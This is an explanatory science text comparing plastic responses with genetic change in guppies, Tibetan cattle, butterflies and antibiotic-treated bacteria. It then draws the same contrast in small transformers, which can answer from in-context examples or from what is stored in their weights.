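A year later, after three or four generations, the researchers collected fish from both new populations, from the source population, and from an older population that had colonised a cichlid-free stream naturally. They bred all four groups in the laboratory for two generations to avoid mistaking the effects of life in the stream for genetic differences. They divided second-generation siblings, within a day of birth, between tanks with and without chemical cues of predation. The cues came from a cichlid that lived in the water supply and ate two guppies a day.

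The researchers measured gene activity in the brains of adult males by counting *transcripts*, the RNA copies that cells make from genes. Of 37,493 transcripts, 135 differed in level from the source population in the same direction in both new populations and in the older cichlid-free one. When the researchers randomly shuffled the population labels on the samples, the median number was 6, so chance alone is unlikely to explain most of the 135. The same direction of change in separate streams suggests selection, since random genetic change would usually differ between streams.

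Suppose a transcript's level is 100 in source fish raised with cichlid cues and 120 in their siblings raised without them. The plastic response to a cichlid-free stream is then +20. If fish from the new populations have a level of 90 without the cues, the evolved change is from 120 to 90, or −30. In the actual data, the two changes were in opposite directions in 120 of the 135 transcripts (89%). In the other 15, the plastic response was negligible.

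Ghalambor and colleagues conclude that the original plastic responses were mostly wrong for the new streams and that selection corrected them quickly. Plasticity in these transcripts also fell by a median of 11%, and it fell most where it had been strongest. However, the researchers did not measure how any transcript affected survival or breeding, and instead inferred the best level from the direction in which the populations evolved.

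### Two objections and a reply

Mallard, Jakšić and Schlötterer (2018), in *Contesting the evidence for non-adaptive plasticity*, argued that the pattern could be a statistical artefact. Measurements from the source fish raised without cichlid cues are used in both comparisons, as the end point of the plastic change and the starting point of the evolved change. If a transcript's true level is 100 in every group but happens to be measured as 110 only in these fish, the plastic change looks like +10 and the evolved change like −10.

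Selecting transcripts that differ between the source population and three others makes this worse, because it favours transcripts whose shared measurement happens to be extreme. Their other measurements are usually closer to the average, an effect called *regression to the mean*. Mallard and colleagues simulated tens of thousands of transcripts with no genetic differences between populations and still found a negative relationship between plastic and evolved change.

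Van Gestel and Weissing (2018), in *Is plasticity caused by single genes?*, raised a different objection. Genes work in networks, so one altered hormone could change many transcripts at once. In their model, the level of transcript *i* is

*G*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ + *w*ᵢ × *H* + random error

where *B*ᵢ is a baseline, *H* is the hormone level and *w*ᵢ is the hormone's effect on that transcript. They set *H* to 0 with predators and, without predators, to 1.6 in the source population and 1.3 in its descendants. A transcript with *w* = 1 then has a plastic change of +1.6 and an evolved change of −0.3. If *w* is −2, the changes are −3.2 and +0.6. Apart from random error, every transcript shows opposite changes, and the simulated share was 87%. Yet only the hormone level differs between the populations, and it could have shifted by chance.

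In a published reply, Ghalambor and colleagues wrote that the simulations by Mallard and colleagues had to reproduce the whole pattern of the data, which includes a strong opposition between plastic and evolved changes, many transcripts that changed in parallel in the two streams, and very few that changed in opposite directions. Only 26 of the 400 combinations of settings that Mallard and colleagues tried met all these criteria. Ghalambor and colleagues also argued that a single hormone would make the 135 transcripts rise and fall together across fish, but few of them were strongly correlated.

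The reply makes it hard to explain the guppy data by chance or by one hormone alone. But the 26 combinations do not give a probability, because nobody knows how likely each one was to match real guppies. The shared measurement could also have raised the 89% figure, even if selection did cause much of the change. Using separate groups of source fish for the two comparisons would remove that error.

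The result may also depend on how long the populations have evolved. *Plasticity, homeostasis, and evolution across timescales*, a conference abstract from the same research, reports the opposite pattern for longer-term evolution in similar streams. Early genetic change may therefore correct the worst responses, while later change follows a different pattern.

### Reversal in other species

Reversal is common in other species too. Ho and Zhang (2018), in *Evolutionary adaptations to new environments generally reverse plastic phenotypic changes*, compared gene activity from several evolution experiments and analysed computer models of metabolism. In nearly every adaptation they examined, genetic changes reversed plastic changes more often than they reinforced them. *Advancing behavioural genomics by considering timescale*, a review, describes a similar result in fruit flies given a new diet.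 The activity of 108 genes changed both immediately and over generations of evolution, and for more than 90% of them the two changes were in opposite directions.

A study of cattle used a finer classification that separates a small correction from a real reversal. In the table, a gene's activity is 100 in the ancestors' old environment and 120 when they move to the new one, a plastic change of +20.

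| Category | Rule | Example: activity in adapted animals |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | Genetic change continues in the plastic direction | 130 |
| Overshooting | Genetic change cancels less than half of the plastic change | 115 |
| Reversion | Genetic change cancels more than half of it | 102 |

By this rule, the transcripts in Van Gestel and Weissing's hormone model would count as overshooting, because the evolved change cancels only about a fifth of the plastic change.

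Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary adaptations generally reverse phenotypic plasticity to restore ancestral phenotypes*, applied the rule to cattle in China. People brought cattle from the lowlands to the Tibetan Plateau about 3,600 years ago, so the researchers used a present-day lowland breed to represent the ancestors. They kept 80 lowland and 32 Tibetan cattle at an altitude of 300 metres, and 26 lowland and 118 Tibetan cattle at 3,500 metres. They took blood samples after six months, and also measured gene activity in heart, lung and liver tissue.

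Lowland cattle had more red blood cells and more haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, at high altitude than at low altitude. Too many red cells thicken the blood and make it harder to pump, although an increase looks helpful where oxygen is scarce. Tibetan cattle at high altitude tended to have lower values, closer to those of lowland cattle at low altitude. The genes showed a similar pattern, with reversion more common than reinforcement.

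Genetic change also affected more genes than plasticity did in the move to high altitude. In the lungs, 221 genes showed a plastic change and 901 showed a genetic one. When Tibetan cattle moved down, plastic changes outnumbered genetic ones, 1,149 to 407. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that plasticity matters more when animals return to an ancestral environment than when they move to a new one.

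The evidence for genetic change is weaker here than in the guppies. Six months in a shared place does not erase the effects of where an animal was born, and the two breeds may differ for reasons other than altitude. The shared-measurement objection also applies, since both comparisons use the lowland cattle at high altitude. Jiang and colleagues included only genes with significant changes and used statistical resampling to classify them, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

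A reversed response was not necessarily harmful. Shivering helps an animal survive in a cold place, and if its descendants evolve thicker fur, they will shiver less. Shivering would then count as reversed if we compared the descendants with their ancestors, although it may have kept the ancestors alive. Ho and Zhang likewise suggest that plasticity may act as an emergency response. In their metabolic models, fitness dropped after the environment changed, even with plasticity, and then largely recovered through evolution, so the organisms no longer needed the emergency state.

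Tree sparrows that colonised high altitudes may be a real example. *Gene expression plasticity followed by genetic change during colonization* reports that evolution reversed plastic changes in gene activity more often than it reinforced them. The paper still credits plasticity with helping the first colonists survive, so the share of reversed genes cannot show how many of the original responses were mistakes.

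### Faster genetic change and more deaths

A plastic response that actually goes in the wrong direction speeds up genetic change but also causes more deaths. In the jumping-optimum example, the population with such a response evolved fastest and disappeared first.

Ghalambor and colleagues acknowledge both effects. They write that a population with many wrong responses must survive a decline in numbers and have enough genetic variation to adapt quickly. Their guppies may have avoided much of the decline because the move freed them from a major cause of death. A wrong response in brain chemistry probably does less harm in a stream without cichlids than in one with a new predator.

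Comparisons of this kind also include only populations that survived. Researchers can measure how Tibetan cattle evolved because their ancestors survived the move to the plateau. Populations that died out because of a wrong-way response left no descendants to compare, so comparing only survivors may make such responses look more useful than they usually are.

Losing a generation would put wall browns under extremely strong selection. In *Has warming weather wrong footed the Wall*, Butterfly Conservation expects this selection to bring inland populations back into step with the climate, if they have the time and ability to adapt before they die out. The relevant trait can evolve. The species has spread north in Sweden since about 2000. Ittonen and colleagues report that northern populations have evolved to enter diapause while the days are still longer than those that trigger it in southern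 populations, which suits places where winter comes earlier. However, these northern populations have not become better at surviving cold, and in the second winter every caterpillar died at the site beyond the current northern limit.

Suppose 1,000 caterpillars face a warm late summer, 100 of them belong to families that enter diapause anyway, and winter kills the offspring of all the others. If we ignore ordinary winter deaths, selection has corrected the timing in a single year, but the population has fallen by 90%. Had there been only 50 caterpillars, five would remain, few enough that chance deaths could wipe them out. If no family entered diapause, as in the areas where all of Van Dyck and colleagues' caterpillars developed directly, selection would have no variation to act on.

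## Bacteria under antibiotics: survival first, resistance later

An antibiotic can kill nearly all the bacteria in a population within hours, much as a badly timed autumn could kill nearly every caterpillar in a wall brown population. Because bacteria divide so fast, researchers can repeat the treatment every day for weeks and sequence the survivors' genes. They can then see whether a population that survives goes on to adapt, and in what order its heritable changes arise.

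### Three ways to survive a dose

*Definitions and guidelines for research on antibiotic persistence* (Balaban, Helaine and colleagues, 2019) gives agreed definitions for three terms that researchers had often mixed up.

*Resistance* is the ability to grow in the presence of a drug. It is usually measured by the minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC), the lowest concentration that stops growth. *Tolerance* is the ability of a whole population to survive a dose for longer without growing in it. The MIC stays the same, but the drug takes longer to kill, say, 99% of the cells. *Persistence* is tolerance in only some cells of a genetically uniform population. Most cells die at the usual speed, but a few *persisters* survive, often because they are dormant and many antibiotics kill only growing cells.

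Suppose a drug kills 99% of ordinary cells each hour, and one cell in 10,000 is a persister that the drug does not kill. A million cells fall to about 10,100 after one hour, 200 after two and 101 after three. The killing then almost stops, and researchers recognise persistence by this sudden flattening of the survival curve. If the survivors regrow without the drug, their descendants are as easy to kill as the original population.

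### How far persistence is plasticity

A persister has the same genes as the cells that die, so its survival involves no heritable change. In most known cases, a stress such as starvation triggers the dormant state, and some cells stay dormant long after food returns. This resembles plasticity with starvation as the cue. But starvation does not generally predict an antibiotic, so surviving the drug looks like a by-product of a response to another stress. Genetically identical cells in one flask also respond differently. A reaction norm with a single value for each environment cannot describe this variation.

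Other persisters appear without a trigger in a well-fed, steadily growing population. They fit diversified bet-hedging better than plasticity. Mathé-Hubert, Amia and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Bacterial Persistence to Antibiotics during a 50,000-Generation Experiment*, describe an alternative in which persisters are simply cells stuck in low activity because of an unavoidable error.

Mutations can change how many cells become persisters or how slowly a drug kills them. In the *hipA7* mutant of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, an unusually large share of cells become persisters in every generation, although each cell is a persister only temporarily.

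| Trait | Do descendants inherit it? | Closest idea from the animals and algae |
|---|---|---|
| Dormancy after starvation | No | Plasticity |
| Dormancy without a trigger | No | Diversified bet-hedging |
| Share of cells that become persisters | Yes | The inherited capacity for a plastic response |
| Tolerance from a mutation | Yes | Heritable change |
| Resistance | Yes | Heritable change |

Harsh conditions can also make a whole population temporarily tolerant without any mutation. Calling a population "tolerant" therefore does not specify whether it survived by plasticity or by heritable change.

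### Ampicillin every day

Levin-Reisman, Ronin and colleagues (2017), in *Antibiotic tolerance facilitates the evolution of resistance*, exposed 14 cultures of *E. coli*, from three strains, to ampicillin for about four and a half hours each day. They used 50 micrograms per millilitre, a concentration comparable to doses used in treatment. Between doses the survivors grew in fresh medium. The researchers repeated the cycle until the bacteria met the clinical definition of resistance, and 11 of the 14 cultures reached a minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC) at least seven times that of their ancestors.

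After three or four cycles, most bacteria were slower to start growing on fresh medium. Mutations had lengthened their *lag phase*, the pause before starved bacteria start dividing again. Ampicillin kills growing cells, so cells that started growing after the dose ended survived. The MIC rose only later, after 7 to 17 cycles. All the resistant cultures had mutations that affect *ampC*, a gene for an enzyme that destroys ampicillin.

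The resistant cells descended from tolerant ones. In each sequenced population, the first resistant clone to establish itself also carried a tolerance mutation, and samples from earlier cycles contained the same tolerance mutation without the one in *ampC*. The order in which tolerance and resistance appeared would not have been enough to show this, because resistant cells from an unrelated lineage could have replaced the late-waking cells. When Levin-Reisman and colleagues restored the original version of the tolerance gene, the bacteria woke at the normal time again and their MIC did not fall, so the two mutations had separate effects. In parallel runs, cultures that started from a tolerant strain became resistant sooner than cultures that started from an ordinary one.

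Tolerance probably came first because mutations at many sites in several genes can cause it, whereas strong ampicillin resistance comes mostly from changes in one short stretch of DNA next to *ampC*. The first *ampC* mutations also gave only partial protection, because they raised the MIC to a level still below the daily dose. They improved survival about as much as tolerance did, so they had no advantage to make up for their rarity.

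The experiment fits the idea that early survival gives organisms time to evolve, but here that survival was mostly due to heritable change rather than plasticity. An inherited tendency to wake late kept the bacteria alive until they evolved resistance. Plasticity contributed mainly because the lag phase, which the mutations prolonged, is itself a temporary response to a lack of food. Plasticity may have played a larger part in one line, whose tolerance mutation made only some of the cells dormant for longer. These persisters were enough for resistance to become established later.

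### Survivors and mutations in numbers

Tolerance helps resistance evolve in two ways. It leaves more survivors in which a resistance mutation can arise, and it makes a partly resistant mutant more likely to survive the next dose. Levin-Reisman and colleagues combine both in one equation for the probability that a mutation establishes itself in a cycle:

*P* = sum over *t* from 0 to *T* − 1 of μ × *N* × 2^*t* × [1 − (1 − *S*)^(2^(*T* − *t*))]

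*N* is the number of survivors, *T* is the number of times they double before the next dose, and μ (mu) is the mutation rate per division. The term μ × *N* × 2^*t* is the number of mutants that arise after *t* doublings. Each mutant leaves 2^(*T* − *t*) descendants by the next dose, and each descendant has a chance *S* of surviving that dose. The term in square brackets is therefore the chance that at least one descendant survives.

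Suppose two populations of 100 million bacteria each, one ordinary and one tolerant, receive a dose of antibiotic, and the survivors then double ten times. An ordinary cell has a 1 in 100,000 chance of surviving the dose, and a tolerant cell has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Mutations for partial resistance arise once in 100 million divisions and make a cell ten times more likely to survive. These values are invented, and the example leaves out mutants present before the first dose.

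| | Ordinary strain | Tolerant strain |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors of the first dose | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Cells after ten doublings | About 1 million | About 100 million |
| Average number of new mutants | 0.01 | 1 |
| Chance that one mutant cell survives the next dose | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that a mutant line establishes itself | 0.001% | 7% |

The tolerant strain's chance is almost 7,000 times greater because it has 100 times as many survivors and each mutant is nearly 70 times as likely to survive the next dose.

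The ordinary population would have about 10 survivors after the second dose and would probably be extinct after the third. The tolerant population would regrow to about 100 million cells between doses for as long as treatment continued, and after ten cycles there would be roughly an even chance that partial resistance had become established in it.

Having more survivors leads to more new mutants only when time for regrowth is limited. If both populations had time to regrow to 100 million cells, each would produce about one new mutant per cycle. The ordinary strain's chance would then be about 0.14% per cycle, still only a fiftieth of the tolerant strain's, because almost all of its mutants would die at the next dose. Using values from their experiment, Levin-Reisman and colleagues calculated that partial resistance would have needed more than 100 cycles to become established without tolerance.

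The example also assumes a constant mutation rate. According to the review *Bacterial Persister Cells as Evolutionary Catalysts of Antibiotic Resistance* (2026), some antibiotics damage DNA and can activate error-prone repair. Survivors of such drugs might mutate faster, and survival would then speed up genetic change, an effect the table leaves out for both populations.

### When too many cells survive

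Populations with more survivors do not always evolve more resistance. In *Bacterial Persistence Modulates the Speed, Magnitude, and Onset of Antibiotic Resistance Evolution*, Boccarella, Ruelens and colleagues (2026) simulated populations of 200 million bacteria for 12 days, with five hours of antibiotic exposure and 19 hours without the drug each day. In the high-persistence populations, 80% of cells could enter the protected state, compared with 5 in 100,000 in the low-persistence populations.

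According to the study's survival equation, the milder of its two main doses leaves about 15 million cells alive when persistence is high and about 900 when it is low. The 15 million cells need fewer than four doublings to refill the flask, which leaves little time for rare mutations to arise and multiply, while the 900 need almost 18. A mutant that the drug cannot harm can increase its share of the population at most 14-fold per dose when persistence is high, but up to about 200,000-fold when it is low. High persistence weakens selection for the mutant because more survivors compete with it for food, much as a good plastic response weakened selection in the jumping-optimum example.

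In the simulations, high persistence therefore favoured common mutations with small effects, and resistance rose slowly. Low persistence led to faster and less predictable jumps to high resistance, with a greater risk of extinction. Under mild treatment, low persistence produced more resistance on average, but beyond a certain severity so many of those populations died out that high persistence produced more. This threshold was lower for small populations than for large ones.

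Boccarella and colleagues compared the model with an experiment in which *E. coli* received the antibiotic amikacin for 12 days, with 24 populations in each condition. They varied persistence by changing the nutrient supply during treatment, not by breeding different strains. Scarce nutrients made more cells persistent than plentiful nutrients did. Populations with high persistence generally survived, with little or no increase in resistance. Under the stronger dose, many low-persistence populations died out, but all the surviving ones had become highly resistant.

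Of these bacterial experiments, this one comes closest to testing plasticity alone, because conditions rather than genes set the initial level of persistence. The populations gained time but made little use of it within 12 days. The result may have other causes, though, because nutrients affect growth and metabolism as well as persistence, and Boccarella and colleagues advise considerable caution in interpreting the data. Their model also keeps persistence fixed, whereas mutations for it can spread during treatment.

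Whether survival has to come before resistance depends partly on the dose. Windels, Cool and colleagues (2024), in *Antibiotic dose and nutrient availability differentially drive the evolution of antibiotic resistance*, treated *E. coli* with a range of amikacin doses and nutrient levels. At low doses, resistance mostly evolved without any increase in persistence. At high doses, persistence mutations spread before or alongside resistance and kept partly resistant bacteria alive. Levin-Reisman and colleagues had calculated that at lower ampicillin concentrations a single mutation could give full resistance, with no need for tolerance. The extra time that persistence or tolerance provides seems to matter most when a single mutation cannot give full resistance.

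The kind of drug may also matter. *Modulating the evolutionary trajectory of tolerance using antibiotics with different metabolic dependencies* reports that *E. coli* evolved tolerance under repeated ampicillin or ciprofloxacin, which kill active cells much better than dormant ones, but not under gentamicin, halicin or mitomycin C, whose killing depends less on metabolism. This division is not strict, since Windels and colleagues saw persistence evolve under amikacin, which belongs to the same family of drugs as gentamicin.

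### Evidence from patients

Doctors sometimes combine two antibiotics so that each kills mutants resistant to the other. *Effect of tolerance on the evolution of antibiotic resistance under drug combinations* (Liu, Gefen and colleagues, 2020) examined how this can fail, using bacteria from two patients whose *Staphylococcus aureus* blood infections had lasted two weeks despite treatment. According to CIDRAP's *Antibiotic tolerance can affect combo treatments, study finds* (2020), one patient first received vancomycin, and tolerant bacteria appeared within four days. Doctors then added rifampicin, and on day 8 they replaced vancomycin with daptomycin.

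The bacteria that had become tolerant to vancomycin were also tolerant to daptomycin. Daptomycin should have killed any cell that became resistant to rifampicin, but it killed the tolerant bacteria too slowly to do so reliably. In laboratory tests with both daptomycin and rifampicin, the tolerant bacteria quickly became resistant to rifampicin, whereas bacteria collected on day 1 did not. In *Bacteria “Tolerant” of One Antibiotic Are More Likely to Develop Resistance*, Andrew Berti, a pharmacist who co-wrote a commentary on the study, told Scientific American that dormant bacteria can wake and reproduce when drug levels fall between doses. That would recreate the daily cycle of the ampicillin experiment in a patient.

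Two patients show that the sequence can occur in people, but not how often it does. Later laboratory work on *S. aureus* is mostly consistent with this sequence. In *Increased Expression of AbcA Efflux Pump Accelerated Resistance Development* (2025), a tolerant strain became resistant to oxacillin earlier than the ordinary strain. The review *Carbon availability in Staphylococcus aureus infection* describes a cleaner comparison by Poon and colleagues, in which deleting a single gene, *gdpP*, made bacteria tolerant without raising their MIC. These bacteria then evolved resistance to two antibiotics faster than their otherwise identical parents.

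Results were different in tuberculosis. In *Within-host evolution of drug tolerance in Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, March, Mchedlishvili and colleagues (2026) tested 28 bacterial strains from 18 patients in Georgia. Tolerance to rifampicin rose up to about 1.5-fold in some patients, but bacteria from patients who stayed infected for years were no more tolerant than those from patients who recovered normally.

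March and colleagues also compared strains that were already resistant to several drugs. Those from the five patients whose bacteria later gained further resistance tended to be less tolerant to moxifloxacin than those from the four patients whose bacteria did not. The difference was not quite statistically significant (*P* = 0.0527), and with so few patients it could easily be due to chance. Still, it is the opposite of what the *E. coli* experiments suggest. They lacked data on how much of each drug reached the bacteria, which can affect both recovery and resistance.

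Tolerance may still matter to patients even if it does not lead to resistance. *Large-scale testing of antimicrobial lethality at single-cell resolution predicts mycobacterial infection outcomes* (2026) found that patients infected with *Mycobacterium abscessus*, a relative of the tuberculosis bacterium, had worse outcomes when their strains survived antibiotics well in the laboratory. This suggests that these strains also survive longer in patients, but it does not show that they evolve resistance as a result.

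It is also unclear how common unusually tolerant bacteria are. Clinical laboratories routinely measure the MIC but not tolerance, so a tolerant stage before resistance would normally go unnoticed. *Antibiotic tolerance and persistence in clinical isolates of Escherichia coli* (2025) applied standardised killing tests to bacteria from patients and found no isolates with increased tolerance to the antibiotics tested, and only one with high persistence.

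## Small transformers: when training favours context and when it favours weights

Bacteria can survive an antibiotic by lying dormant or by mutating. Similarly, a transformer in training can reduce its errors by learning to use the examples in its context, called *in-context learning*, or by storing the answers in its weights. Ku and colleagues tested whether changing conditions and reliable cues favour in-context learning, as they favour plasticity in organisms, and whether stable conditions favour storage in weights, as they favour genetic evolution.

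### Sine curves and handwritten characters

Ku and colleagues trained a small four-layer transformer for 50,000 steps. In each step the model answered 128 prompts, and the training algorithm then adjusted the weights slightly to reduce the errors. All 128 prompts followed the same rule, which could change before the next step, much as a population might meet new conditions in each generation.

In the first task, the rule was a sine curve with a particular height and horizontal position. The prompt gave ten points on the curve, and the model had to predict its value at another point. In the second task, the rule assigned 0 or 1 to each of 1,623 handwritten characters from Omniglot, a collection covering many alphabets. The prompt showed two labelled characters and then a third to label, which was always the same character as one of the first two.

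| | Sine curves | Handwritten characters |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable prompt | Little random error in the ten points | The labels in the prompt are usually right |
| Unreliable prompt | Large random error in the ten points | The labels are right only half of the time |
| Stable environment | The curve barely changes between steps | Labels rarely flip between steps |
| Volatile environment | Each step has an unrelated curve | Every label is a new coin toss at each step |

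A single number, *s*, measures stability in both tasks, from 0 (most volatile) to 1 (constant). For the characters, it is the correlation between a character's label in one step and its label in the next. For the sine curves, it determines how the height and the position change:

next value = *s* × current value + (1 − *s*) × new random value

Ku and colleagues combined 11 levels of stability with 12 levels of reliability in each task, and trained three models for every combination.

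### A score for the two strategies

During training, both strategies often lead to the same answer. To separate them, Ku and colleagues regularly tested the models with prompts whose examples followed a new rule, which generally disagreed with the current training rule. They calculated the model's error twice, first against the answer that fits the examples (*E*_context) and then against the answer that fits the training rule (*E*_weights):

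score = *E*_weights / (*E*_context + *E*_weights)

Suppose the examples imply a value of 0.8 and the training curve implies −0.4. A model that predicts 0.6 has squared errors of 0.04 and 1.00, so its score is 0.96 and it relies mostly on context. A model that predicts −0.3 has squared errors of 1.21 and 0.01, so its score is about 0.01 and it relies mostly on its weights. A score near 0.5 is harder to interpret, because a model that has learned neither strategy can also score near 0.5.

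### Stable environments favour weights

In the sine task, the score fell as the environment became more stable, most steeply as *s* approached 1. Reliable prompts raised the score when stability was low or moderate. When the curve hardly changed, models relied on their weights even when the prompts were reliable.

The character task had a sharper threshold. Up to a stability of about 0.95, the score depended mainly on how often the labels in the prompt were right. As stability approached 1, the models switched to relying on their weights, except when the labels in the prompt were always right.

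The threshold was probably so high because weights change slowly and can store a label only if it lasts long enough. At a stability of 0.95, a character's label flips with a probability of 2.5% per step, so it lasts 40 steps on average. The 128 questions in each step are drawn from 1,623 characters, so the model has to label a given character only about three times before its label flips. At 0.999, a label lasts 2,000 steps on average, and the model has to label the character nearly 160 times.

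In the sine task, a higher stability *s* makes the curves more alike as well as slower to change, because each new height and position is partly an average of earlier ones. At a stability of 0.8, the heights and positions vary only a third as much as they do at 0. A model could then do fairly well by storing one average curve, without identifying the current one. Some of the apparent effect of stability may therefore come from a narrower range of conditions. The character task avoids this problem because half of the labels are 1 on average at any stability.

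### Which strategy comes first

The two tasks also differed in how the models changed during training. When the character labels never changed, models relied heavily on context at first and then gradually shifted to their weights, at a speed that depended on how reliable the prompts were. Ku and colleagues compare this shift with genetic assimilation. In the sine task, at a stability of 0.8, reliance on context started lower and rose during training, especially when the prompts were reliable.

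To explain the difference, Ku and colleagues propose a *relative-cost hypothesis*, that a model first adopts whichever strategy is easier to learn. Storing 1,623 labels takes a long time, whereas looking for a matching character in the prompt is fairly simple. With sine curves, storing one curve as a first approximation is easier than working out an arbitrary curve from ten points.

They tested this by making the labels easier to memorise, reducing the number of characters in stages from 1,623 to 100 while keeping stability at 0.999 and the labels in the prompt 95% reliable. With 100 characters, the order reversed. Models relied on their weights at first, and their use of context rose gradually. This is good evidence for the hypothesis because only the amount to memorise changed.

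For a later presentation, Ku and colleagues also directly measured how hard strategies are to learn. They used *prequential codelength*, which adds up a model's prediction errors on new data as it learns, so a strategy the model learns quickly has a low total. The two tasks had opposite profiles on this measure, as the hypothesis predicts. In the abstract of the conference version, they attribute the shifts to a tension between how easy a strategy is to learn and how well it eventually performs.

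Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found similar trade-offs in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, which compared transformers with two ideal strategies in three kinds of task. One strategy, memorising, assumes that every prompt follows a rule from training, while the other also allows for new rules. They could predict the models' behaviour throughout training from how well each strategy fitted the data and how complex it was. Memorising more rules takes a more complex solution, and the time before memorising took over grew more than proportionally with the number of rules.

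*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) describes models that became dependent on the examples in their prompts. Researchers trained models on simple operations with different numbers of examples, then tested them with examples that contradicted what they had learned. Dependence grew steadily with prompt length for operations on binary digits and text strings, but did not change for arithmetic with the last digits of numbers. The researchers conclude that dependence develops where the extra examples offer an easier solution than learning the rule.

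### The fading of in-context learning

Before Ku and colleagues, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) observed that reliance on context can fade. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, they trained larger transformers, usually with 12 layers, on Omniglot characters. Each prompt contained eight labelled images, three of which showed the character the model had to label. A character's label never changed, so a model could either read it from the prompt or store it in its weights. Earlier researchers had trained similar models for 500,000 steps and seen no decline in the use of context. Singh and colleagues trained theirs for up to 50 million steps, and the models lost the ability to use new labels from the prompt while their training error kept falling.

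Making the models deeper did not prevent this. Using more characters, or a moderately uneven mixture of common and rare ones, delayed it. Singh and colleagues suggest that the delay from uneven mixtures may explain why nobody had yet reported such a loss in large language models, since natural language contains many rare words.

Only *L2 regularisation*, which adds a penalty for large weights to the training error, seemed to stop the decline, at least for as long as the experiments lasted. With a moderate penalty, the models kept using context, and their use of stored labels faded instead. In most biological models, the resources needed for upkeep count against plasticity, but here the penalty counted against the stored labels, probably because storing thousands of them takes larger weights than a general rule for finding a match.

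A similar decline occurred in MultiBERT, a language model trained on real text. According to *Dual Process Learning* (2024), early in training the model inferred the part of speech of meaningless random words from their position in a sentence, and researchers could detect this in its internal activity. By the end of training, they could identify the part of speech no better than chance. The model had come to rely on what it had stored about each familiar word, which doesn't help with words it has never seen.

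Later training can also reduce the use of context. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) attributes one such loss to *instruction fine-tuning*, in which developers train a language model on example requests and answers. If the model already knows many of the answers, it can learn to neglect the text that a user supplies. The paper's remedy is to mark the training examples that depend on that text. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the rise and fall of in-context learning in a simplified theoretical model that chooses between two predictors, one that uses context and one that uses weights. The paper also produces similar behaviour in a large language model by fine-tuning it on different collections of prompts.

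*An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning* (2026) reports the same transition between using context and memorising in a one-layer transformer built from transistors, so the switch does not depend on ordinary computer hardware either.

### What replaces it

If the fading amounted to genetic assimilation, a transformer would end up answering without help from the prompt. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, tested this in a two-layer transformer, again with handwritten characters.

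Suppose a model is trained to give character X the label 24 and character Y the label 25. In one test, the prompt swapped the two labels and then asked about X. Early in training the model followed the prompt and answered 25, but later it followed its weights and answered 24. If the prompt contained neither the character nor its correct label, though, the fully trained model did hardly better than chance. It still needed the correct label to appear somewhere in the prompt, even next to the wrong character, and used its weights to choose among the labels there.

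By that standard, this model had not assimilated its answers, because its weights had changed how it responded to the cue. Such a hybrid would count as relying on weights under Ku and colleagues' score, which measures only which answer a model gives when context and weights disagree. Their test prompts always included the relevant character with a label, so it is also unproven that their models' behaviour resembles assimilation.

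The two strategies also depended on each other. Both used almost the same second layer, and the shift between them came from changes in the first. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on prompts it could solve only from context, it learned very slowly. When they gave it the second layer of a model that had already developed the hybrid strategy, it learned quickly. Ku and colleagues ask whether in-context learning might speed up learning in weights, as Baldwin thought plasticity could help heritable change. In this experiment, the slower hybrid strategy instead helped the faster in-context one.

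Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, question whether fading requires two competing mechanisms. They studied *kernel regression*, which predicts an answer from the similarity between a new case and its training examples. The similarity measure is fixed, so the method has no internal circuits that could develop or compete. Each prompt gave seven noisy examples of a linear rule, and the training data contained only 16 rules.

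As the training data grew, the method first learned the average of the 16 rules, then a solution that also worked fairly well on new rules. Finally it memorised the 16 rules, and its errors on new ones rose again. The solution that worked on new rules was approximately a simplified version of the memorised one, so Turnbull and Simon describe generalising as a stage on the way to memorising. Their experiments used at most 50,000 training prompts, and they calculated the curve beyond that from theory. In transformers, they substantially delayed memorising by changing the statistical pattern of the training rules without changing their number.

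Even the final, memorised solution uses the prompt, giving the most weight to whichever of the 16 rules best fit the seven examples. Such a model remains plastic within the range of conditions it was trained on, but fails on rules outside that range. Biologists would expect much the same of a reaction norm that selection had shaped under only 16 sets of conditions. As with the nematodes, a test over too narrow a range could make it look as if this plasticity had been lost.

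### When the prompt is never wrong

If the labels in the prompts were always right, Ku and colleagues' models could keep relying on context even when the characters' labels never changed. Ku and colleagues note that biologists would usually expect plasticity to disappear in such an environment, because maintaining it takes resources. They suggest that if relying on context and relying on weights work equally well, the resources needed to learn or run each strategy may determine which one a model uses.

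The result is closer to biology than it seems, since plasticity without costs or errors did not decline in the simulations of a sudden shift either. Errors in the prompt can explain why a model would switch from following it to using stored labels. If the prompt is right 95% of the time and the labels never change, a model that follows the prompt gets one answer in 20 wrong, while a model that has stored the labels gets none wrong. If the prompt is always right, switching does not improve accuracy.

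However, the prompt labels in the 2023 experiment were also always right, and the use of context still faded. Singh and colleagues suspect this happened because the prompt showed the same character as the question but in a different person's handwriting, and a transformer cannot match two different images perfectly. When they put exactly the same image in the prompt and the question in 2025, the use of context persisted, so a cue has to be recognisable as well as correct.

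Training length could also matter. Ku and colleagues trained each model on 6.4 million prompts over 50,000 steps. In the two-layer transformer, the shift away from context lasted from about 3 million to 20 million prompts. The models and settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but a longer run might have shown some fading even with perfect prompts.

### Training is not a population

*Gradient descent*, the usual method of training, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

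new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the error

Genetic change in the earlier models has a similar form, with inherited variance in place of the learning rate. But inherited variance can run out, whereas the researcher sets the learning rate. Ku and colleagues raised the learning rate over the first 1,000 steps and then gradually lowered it, so their models changed slowly late in training, regardless of the environment.

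Natural selection also works on variants that arise whether or not they would be useful. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) classifies gradient descent as cumulative selection but does not call it natural selection. It acknowledges the objection that the slope of the error steers the variation.

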